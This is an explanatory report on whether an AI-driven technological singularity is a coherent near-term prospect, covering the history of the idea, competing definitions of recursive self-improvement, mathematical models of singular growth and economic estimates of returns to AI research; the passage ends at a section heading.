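# Whether an AI-driven digital singularity is a coherent near-term prospect: the arguments for and against

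## What a digital singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict human affairs from earlier experience. A digital singularity would come from software and computing hardware rather than biological enhancement or some other technology. The usual proposed mechanism is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help design better AI systems, which are then better at designing the next ones. Authors disagree about whether such a loop could produce runaway progress, how soon it could do so, and even what "singularity" ought to mean.

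### How the idea developed

The term "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam (1958), an obituary titled *John von Neumann*. It recalls a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark does not mention machines more intelligent than people. Later authors often quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but the wording is Ulam's. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even an infinite one. If Ulam meant the term strictly, which is a guess, it suggests a loss of predictability more than a quantity rising steeply.

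In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

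Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the idea of intelligence creating greater intelligence. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, date his first use of the phrase "technological singularity" to 1988. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, made the phrase popular. It described "a point where our models must be discarded", caused by greater-than-human intelligence that would create still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale. Vinge thought von Neumann was talking about ordinary progress, and held that there would be no true singularity without superhuman minds.

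The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces his definition, which is a period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His argument relies on exponential trends in technology, but an exponential curve has no special point because it looks the same from every date. A singularity of Kurzweil's kind therefore has to be the moment when the level of technology crosses some threshold, and the curve alone doesn't show where that threshold lies.

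Vinge allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces and biology. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) reduced these to two scenarios, one in which AI overtakes people and one in which people enhance themselves. He blamed much of the public confusion on newspapers that mixed up the two. A digital singularity belongs to the AI scenario.

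### Three claims that share the word

Enthusiasts have also confused different ideas of the singularity. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were mixing up three schools of thought: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Although mild versions of the three support one another, the strong versions conflict. For instance, anyone who extends the current trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human machines will neither speed up the trend nor make the future unforeseeable.

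To judge whether a digital singularity is coherent, it helps to divide the senses of the word slightly differently, because the mathematical sense causes much of the confusion. In that sense, a singularity occurs when a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Such curves don't require AI. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted equations of this type to the very long run of human population and technology, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. World population growth has in fact slowed since the 1960s. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. They expect the model to fit for a while and then fail, as an exponential model of a growing animal population fails when the food runs out. The objection that nothing real can be infinite is therefore true, but it does little to refute the people it is aimed at.

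A self-reinforcing rise in AI ability is distinct from a singularity. AI systems at one laboratory might speed up its research so that each year brings more progress than the last, until progress levels off after five years, far above where it began. Nothing would have become infinite, and forecasters who had measured the feedback loop carefully might even have predicted the whole rise.

A singularity can also mean a break in predictability. Suppose that engineers use ordinary methods to build a single machine far cleverer than any person, and that it never helps to build another. There is no runaway loop or infinite curve, but governments and companies that act on the machine's advice may still do things that no one could have extrapolated from the past. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of this idea with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that to know where it would move, you would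 have to play as well as it does. The example proves less than it seems to, because a spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still bet quite safely on Deep Blue to win. Anyone who says that the future becomes unpredictable should therefore specify which features of it do.

Some economists define a singularity by a rate of economic growth, so one can at least check whether it has happened. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes William Nordhaus, who sets the mark at growth above 20 percent a year, and Robin Hanson, who writes of a world economy that doubles every week to month instead of every 15 years or so. Eden instead argued that all careful accounts combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But Eden's own survey includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence and denies discontinuity, so one can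 hold some of these claims without the others.

### How developers make and measure AI models

The present debate depends mostly on the claim of a self-reinforcing rise, which requires some terms to state precisely. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text, compares its predictions of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. Developers then stop adjusting the numbers and run the model, either to answer questions or to work through longer jobs as an agent.

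All of this uses compute, or computing power. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, often in small trial runs, before anyone commits a large training run to them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three because a laboratory could have plenty of one and still be held back by a shortage of another.

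Developers can improve a model by spending more training compute or by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how good the methods are. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so it doubles if a new technique reaches last year's level with half the compute. A simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller account would also cover what models can do with their training, and that some methods help only at large scale.

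Economists measure how strongly one thing responds to another with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If research output has a constant elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, doubling that number raises output by about 41 percent. Each link in the self-improvement loop, such as the response of research progress to better AI, has its own elasticity.

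Ability is harder to measure than efficiency. One common measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes on about half of its attempts, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a twelve-hour horizon therefore fails on about half the tasks that take a skilled human twelve hours, though it may spend only minutes on each. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company's Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about twelve hours two years later.

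The other common measure is a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version (AECI). Cunningham and colleagues warn that both the time horizon and the ECI have flaws. The units of any such index are arbitrary, and a line that is straight on one scale can bend upward on another, so a claim that AI ability is "accelerating" means little without a stated scale.

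### Recursive self-improvement and its rival definitions

Writers agree that recursive self-improvement involves using AI to make better AI, but they disagree about how much feedback the term requires. Researchers at METR found that some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback at all. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than any exponential. Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By the loosest definition, it began years ago; Ord's examples include an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Favaro and Clark wrote that, by their stricter definition, it had not yet happened. Clark has also used the term more broadly. According to Cunningham's collection, Clark distinguished, also in June 2026, between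 a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity merely compounds.

Usage seems to vary partly because people want the phrase for different purposes. A company wants a milestone it can warn about. METR's researchers want to forecast how capable AI will be, so they care about the strength of the feedback, not about when humans stop being involved. Many engineers just want a name for a technique. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same terms ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") used for everything from a model that revises its own output to AI that conducts AI research.

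Cunningham and colleagues gave up on the phrase as a technical term and defined four others:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have one.
- R&D automatability means that AI, working alone and at equal cost, can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. Companies may still employ the humans.
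- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI is enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.
- An intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Automated research and accelerating progress are easily confused, though either can happen without the other. If AI took over every research job at a laboratory but each discovery made the next one harder to find, research could continue without people and still slow down. Progress could also speed up every year while a fixed number of people kept choosing the research questions, if the AI helping them improved quickly enough.

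The last of the four definitions is stricter than ordinary usage. Good's passage does not mention infinity, and in 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used "intelligence explosion" to mean extremely fast AI progress from a runaway loop. This report uses the looser sense and reserves "singular growth" for the infinite case.

| Term | Meaning from here on | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI contributes to the making of better AI | Full automation, or any acceleration |
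| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs | The absence of human researchers |
| Intelligence explosion | A rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability | Infinity, even in theory |
| Software intelligence explosion | Self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone | More or better chips |
| Super-exponential growth | Growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve | Infinity at a finite date |
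| Singular growth | Growth whose mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date | That the real quantity gets there |

A digital singularity could draw on advances in hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, one that also needs AI-driven advances in chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI-driven gains in chip production as well. AI will probably automate the software feedback loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

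### Good's argument in steps

Good went from ultraintelligent machine to explosion in a couple of sentences and called the result unquestionable. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So that machine could design a better machine than people can.
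4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on through many generations.
5. The gains do not shrink from one generation to the next so quickly that the process fizzles out.
6. No outside input, such as chips, data, experiments or human permission, holds the process to an ordinary pace.
7. So machine intelligence rises rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Ord points out that repetition (step 4) is only implicit in Good. Cunningham and colleagues object to steps 5 and 6, because with diminishing returns or a bottleneck, the explosion might not follow even if the ultraintelligent machine exists. Whether ability keeps growing depends on step 5. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, ability compounds for as long as the process runs. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, ability levels off about 21 percent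 above its starting point. The philosopher David Chalmers, restating Good's argument in 2010, made the assumption in step 5 explicit as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Step 1, however, assumes more than the argument needs. A machine that is bad at poetry and diplomacy could still start the loop if it were good enough at AI research, so Eth and Davidson begin with AI that can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. This weaker assumption may also lead to a weaker conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI improves quickly at AI research without improving much at broader, economically valuable tasks. Step 7 would then hold for AI research but not for human intelligence in general.

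An intelligence explosion becomes a singularity only if the rise in intelligence changes the wider world so fast that past experience stops being a guide. Vinge added this premise. The claim at issue is also about the near term, which here means within the next few years, counting from late 2026, or about a decade at most. Good's seven steps set no timescale, so a loop that took a century to get going could satisfy all of them.

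## Whether growth without limit in finite time is possible

Equations of self-improvement can reach infinity at a finite date, so singular growth is at least mathematically coherent. But the simplest equations leave out the time each round of improvement takes. Ord showed that once a model includes this time, singular growth is possible only if the time shrinks quickly towards zero, which almost certainly can't happen in real AI development. Growth that overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite is much easier to achieve, and it could still be extremely fast.

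### The standard equation

Most models of the loop start from one equation. Let A stand for an AI system's ability on some scale, and let dA/dt be the rate at which ability rises. Then

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the pace and the exponent r sets how strongly present ability feeds further progress. If r is 0, ability makes no difference to the rate of progress. If r is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate, and if r is 2, doubling ability quadruples it. Economists' models of research give reasons for preferring one value of r to another, but the consequences of each value are the same wherever it comes from. With k at 1 per year and ability starting at 1, they are:

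| Exponent r | Shape of growth | Ability after ten years | When ability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 4.6 | Never |
| 0 | Straight line | 11 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 36 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | About 22,000 | Never |
| 1.01 | Hyperbolic | About 38,000 | After 100 years |
| 1.05 | Hyperbolic | About 1 million | After 20 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | No value | After 1 year |

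If the exponent r is below 1, ability rises forever, but by a shrinking percentage each year. If r is exactly 1, the percentage stays constant. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. When r is 2, for example, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, and all the doublings together take one year.

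In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) was surprised to find that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future but never disappears. For a claim about the near term, when the singularity occurs matters as much as whether it does. With an exponent of 1.01, ability after ten years is less than twice what plain exponential growth would give, and the singularity is still ninety years away.

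Some economists have rejected every exponent above 1 on principle. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), they required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. The second requirement rules out every exponent below 1, so together they allow only exact exponential growth. Sandberg thought these requirements were too strict for a highly simplified model. He pointed to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of those theories without discrediting them elsewhere.

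### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Raising A to a power is only a convenience, so Ord allows any function f, with dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to gain a little more ability is the size of the gain divided by the current speed, or dA/f(A). Adding up these small times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). If the integral is finite, ability becomes infinite after that amount of time. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition. The function must also stay above zero from the starting level up, because growth stops at any level where f falls to zero.

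For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral of 1/f(A) from 1 to infinity is exactly 1, so A reaches infinity after one year. For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach a given level is the logarithm of that level. The logarithm has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity.

The case f(A) = A log A lies between these two. The relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so ability eventually overtakes every exponential. Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth. The time needed to reach a given level depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of that level, which grows very slowly but also has no upper limit, so ability remains finite on every date. If ability starts at about 2.7, it passes a trillion after 3.3 years and a 1 followed by a hundred zeros after 5.4 years. It has to start above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and ability would never grow.

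A small change in the assumed rate of progress can determine whether growth becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec found the same doubly exponential growth when he set the rate to x(1 + log x), but when he squared the logarithm, growth again became infinite in finite time.

Ord thinks the A log A form, under which growth doesn't become infinite in finite time, could arise naturally. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers at work, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, had proposed much the same thing in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil compared knowledge to a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, and he rejected a faster form because he thought infinite information too unlikely.

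In continuous models, this remains a narrow range of possibilities. A little duplicated effort among researchers, or a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find, would move growth outside that range. Ord says he would have treated it as an interesting footnote if he hadn't gone on to ask how long each cycle of the loop takes.

### Why the length of the loop matters

A laboratory's AI improves in steps rather than continuously. Researchers, human or artificial, find a better method and use it to train a new system, and only then can that system help them find the next method.

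If ability starts at 1 and again grows continuously at dA/dt = A² per year, it reaches 2 after six months, 12 after eleven months and infinity after a year. If it instead increases once a year by the square of its current level, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is doubly exponential, but ability remains finite after every step because each step adds a finite number to its own square. The continuous version reaches infinity because each gain immediately speeds up further growth.

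Shorter steps make the two versions more alike. With monthly steps, each adding a twelfth of A², ability is only about 6.9 when the continuous version becomes infinite. Six months later it is 5.9 million, and a month after that it is nearly 3 trillion. The monthly version never becomes infinite, but that would be little reassurance to anyone living through it.

Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date, and singular growth is impossible however much each step adds. If it keeps shrinking towards zero, whether singular growth is possible depends on how fast it shrinks. Steps of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on take one year in total. Steps of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and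 so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. The first thousand take about seven and a half years and the first million about fourteen.

Ord's theorem puts this exactly. When ability rises in steps, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The step times have a finite sum.
- Ability grows without bound as the steps continue.

If the step times have no finite sum, only finitely many steps happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at that date. If ability has a bound, even infinitely many steps can't take it past that bound. If the step times have a finite sum and the steps raise ability without bound, then infinitely many steps are complete by a fixed date, and ability has passed every finite level by then.

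Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, every step multiplies ability by 2^A, but the step times shrink only as 1/n, where n is the step number, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth step adds only 1/n to ability, but the step times shrink as 1/n^1.01, and growth is singular. A curve that is singular in the mathematical sense can still be unremarkable for generations. If the first step in this second example takes a year, ability becomes infinite after about a century, but with one year to go it has risen by only about 461 units, even though the loop has run 10^200 times.

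The generation time, which is how long each step of improvement takes, is easy to confuse with the doubling time, which also depends on how much each step adds. Suppose a system improves tenfold in its first year, a hundredfold in its second and ten-thousandfold in its third. If this pattern continues, its doubling time falls towards zero, but as long as each step takes a year, its capability can't become infinite in finite time.

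Ord's result also holds when progress is continuous rather than stepwise, as it may be in a large laboratory with many projects running at once. He considers a smooth model in which today's rate of progress depends on the ability reached one generation time ago. With a fixed delay of a year, progress over the coming year depends entirely on levels already reached, all of them finite, so growth over that year is finite too. Growth is singular only if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

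Human population growth, which is limited by a minimum generation time, has already provided a test of a model that reaches infinity in finite time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist, and two of his students fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over some 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve predicted population better than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it around 1993. Sandberg estimates that population departed from this kind of curve at about 1970. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits another hyperbola to the years from 1700 to 2000, with infinity in 2030, so the date of failure depends partly on the choice of curve.

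On a hyperbola of this type, the next doubling always takes half the time that remains. By 2006, with twenty years left, the world's population would have had to double in ten years, which is less time than a child takes to grow up. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, whose work Sandberg summarises, kept the feedback in the model but removed the infinity by allowing for the finite pace of human reproduction. Actual population growth fell below the curve before that limit would have forced it to, partly because people had fewer children.

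### Machines that speed up their own design

AI researchers proposed models of this kind long before the present debate. In a simple version that Ord credits to Ray Solomonoff, one of the field's founders, AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the AI's speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. This model meets both of Ord's conditions. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year and so on, and computers are infinitely fast after four years.

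In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) supposed that the price of computing was halving every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. AI systems would enlarge that community at a rate set by how much people spent on them. If a year's spending, at the starting price, bought as much AI capacity as the whole human community had, the model would reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as in the first case. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the eleven years of the middle case.

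Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how weak the feedback between knowledge and computing power could be and still produce infinite growth in finite time. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, but soon judged this too optimistic because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. The equations still produced a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in direct proportion to knowledge.

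Ord's step times illustrate the difference. Suppose speed is all that limits the loop. If machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first, the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total time grows without limit. If they are n² times as fast, the steps take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and all of them together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first.

Each of these singular models requires steps that take almost no time. In the version where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it, install it and start work on it. Ord thinks that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and that designing a better way to do a model's main training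 run takes months. Even the software loop, which Forethought expects to have the shortest delays, includes training new models.

Some self-improvement loops do run in seconds. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model its tools and instructions, and then use the new version. But this changes only a small part of what makes the agent good at AI research, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly while the model itself stays the same. He also expects that if AI made its own training more efficient, training times would fall for a while and then reach a minimum.

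If every doubling must take at least some minimum time, ability cannot become infinite in finite time. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling also takes three months. From that point, ability still rises sixteenfold every year.

### What exactly goes to infinity

So far A has stood for "ability" on an unspecified scale, but the shape of its growth depends on the scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

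Taking the logarithm of a measure of ability doesn't change whether its growth is singular. If ability becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, and the reverse is also true. Super-exponential growth, however, may not remain super-exponential, since the logarithm of a doubly exponential quantity grows only exponentially.

Other changes of measure can make an infinity disappear. Suppose an AI system fails on 4 percent of its tasks this year, then on 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 percent. Its accuracy rises in equal steps from 96 to 100 percent, while the average number of tasks per failure goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. Both measures describe the same system, so the infinite value involves no paradox. Ord makes this point using failure-free running time and compares it with the early mathematics of black holes. Those equations had an infinity at a black hole's edge, and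 physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An infinite horizon would mean that the failure rate no longer rose with task length, which Ord equates with perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it wouldn't show general intelligence. The system might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or having original ideas, and another system might do much harder work with far less compute. An infinite horizon would also be hard to measure, because the longest tasks in the set take a person about 16 hours.

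Many recent models avoid the problem of defining intelligence by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency. When A goes to infinity in such a model, a fixed stock of chips can run an unlimited number of AI workers. Ord prefers to call this a labour explosion. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, because those workers could also try to make AI more intelligent. But unlimited labour might not produce every kind of ability. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On other tasks, performance could level off however much compute is available.

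A completed singularity is therefore not always physically absurd, because some measures can become infinite without anything in the world becoming infinite. But these measures tend not to be the ones that could drive the feedback loop. Singular growth needs the time between AI generations to approach zero, and a longer failure-free running time, for example, doesn't by itself make the next generation arrive sooner.

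### How an explosion might unfold

With the infinity removed, Ord considers the following phases plausible. While people do all the research, ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, ability approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens into an S.

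The third of these phases depends on each cycle of the loop improving ability by a constant percentage. If each cycle adds only a constant amount, growth is linear instead. Either way, the most dramatic phase ends because the loop can't get any shorter, possibly long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence.

People in the middle of the super-exponential phase could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity, because under the standard equation a rising growth rate always leads to one. But suppose some measure of ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. It would rise about 310-fold in the first year and keep accelerating for ever without becoming infinite.

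Ord warns that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The exponent r is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to ability. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against. But the blow-up condition and Ord's two conditions on stepwise growth concern the whole course of growth, including levels of ability that nobody has yet observed. Feedback could be weak now and strong later, or the reverse. Noise also makes it hard to tell similar exponents apart. An exponent of 1.01 leads to infinite ability in finite time and an exponent of 1 does not, but after ten years, when ability has risen more than 20,000-fold, the two curves differ only by a factor of 1.7, which no existing test of AI ability could detect.

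This is a bigger problem for claims about where the process ends than for forecasts of the next few years, which depend mainly on the next few cycles of the loop. Companies can measure the generation time for those cycles. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main training run and for the later stage that rewards models for checkable answers. He would also watch how the elasticity changes, and how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

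Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". He doesn't find this very reassuring, because progress could be dangerous without a singularity, or even without continued acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stayed at that pace, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate, and safety research, company boards and governments might not speed up to match. A rival three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

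## How strong the self-improvement loop must be

Whether AI progress can accelerate by itself depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to research effort, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. The balance between these effects determines the exponent r in the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^r, which economists can estimate from research data. By one rough estimate from September 2026, the feedback from AI was still too weak to sustain acceleration, but a plausible change to a single input would reverse that result.

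### Research with human researchers

In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, technology grew at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its research force would double its growth rate for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this. Research had expanded greatly and growth hadn't sped up to match. His revised model is now the usual starting point for work on AI progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

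growth rate of A = θL^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology (for AI, algorithmic efficiency), L is research effort and θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. When several teams pursue the same discovery, much of their work is redundant, so doubling the number of researchers usually produces less than twice the progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling them produces 62 percent more progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at a percentage rate 34 percent lower. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing but never stops. Jones (1998) concluded in *Growth* that exponential growth cannot last in this model without a growing population to supply more researchers.

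Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This finding is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. In Jones's model this ratio settles at λ/β, which economists call the return to research. The return can stay high even as ideas get steadily harder to find (β above zero), and it matters more than that difficulty once the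 technology starts doing the research itself.

### When AI does the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered that case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do every job in AI research and that the stock of chips is fixed. In their simplest example, the chips can at first run one AI, which writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs.

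Suppose that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they need only 1.5 months and then about five weeks. If this second series continued for ever, it would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, although Ord showed that this would require the generation time to shrink to zero. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows less than twofold with each doubling, because the workforce doubles each time too.

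Jones's equation gives the same result. On fixed chips, the number of AI workers is proportional to their efficiency, so A can replace L. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.6, the exponent r in the standard equation is 0.4 when a fixed number of people do the research and 1.1 when AI does it.

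Researchers can estimate the return now, while people still do much of the work, by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought collected several of Epoch AI's estimates. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

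Extending these numbers to AI research in general took a good deal of judgement. Forethought allowed for a return up to twice as high because improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from training, and up to twice as high again because efficiency figures leave out new abilities. Its best guess was therefore about 1 to 4. But all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing fast, and some of it may have depended on that growth. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowered its guess to about 0.5 to 2, a range in which either a fizzle or an explosion is possible.

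The underlying data are also weaker than a single ratio suggests. For chess programs, the estimate depends on whether one counts only the people who work on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group tends to grow much faster in a new field, which makes the return look lower. More fundamentally, Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that assumption, but data that cannot rule it out can hardly establish whether the return is 0.8 or 1.2.

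### Two loops and one threshold

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers the present, when people and AI do research together. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, current algorithmic efficiency directly affects how easily researchers can improve it. This is Jones's effect, with an elasticity of 1−β, or 0.4 if β is 0.6.

In the other loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its two links. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises ability by 2 percent, and a 1 percent gain in ability speeds up improvement by 0.25 percent, the loop has an elasticity of 0.5. The choice of scale for ability doesn't affect this result. On a scale that counted the same gain in ability as 4 percent, the second link would be half as strong and the product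 would still be 0.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the two elasticities add up to more than 1. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of improvements divided by the current level of efficiency, so when efficiency doubles, the flow has to more than double for the growth rate to rise.

If two loops have strengths of 0.4 and 0.5, they sum to 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency raises the flow of improvements by a factor of 1.87, so the growth rate falls by about 7 percent. If the strengths are 0.4 and 0.7, they sum to 1.1, the flow rises by a factor of 2.14, and the growth rate rises by about 7 percent. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the second takes about 13 months in the weaker case and 11 in the stronger. Few outside observers would notice that difference, but it compounds, so ten doublings take about 14 years in the weaker case and seven and a half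 in the stronger.

These examples assume that the elasticities stay constant, which they probably won't. A shortage of human work, compute or data could weaken the loop through AI ability just as it started to matter.

The basic rule also holds compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to include money, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. In the extended formula, the software part of the weaker example counts for 0.5/(1−0.4), or 0.83, so the economic loops have to supply only the remaining 0.17 needed to reach 1. An AI industry could therefore accelerate even if its software loop alone would be too weak to sustain acceleration. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly, which makes the loops less important for a sudden explosion.

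### How close the loop is

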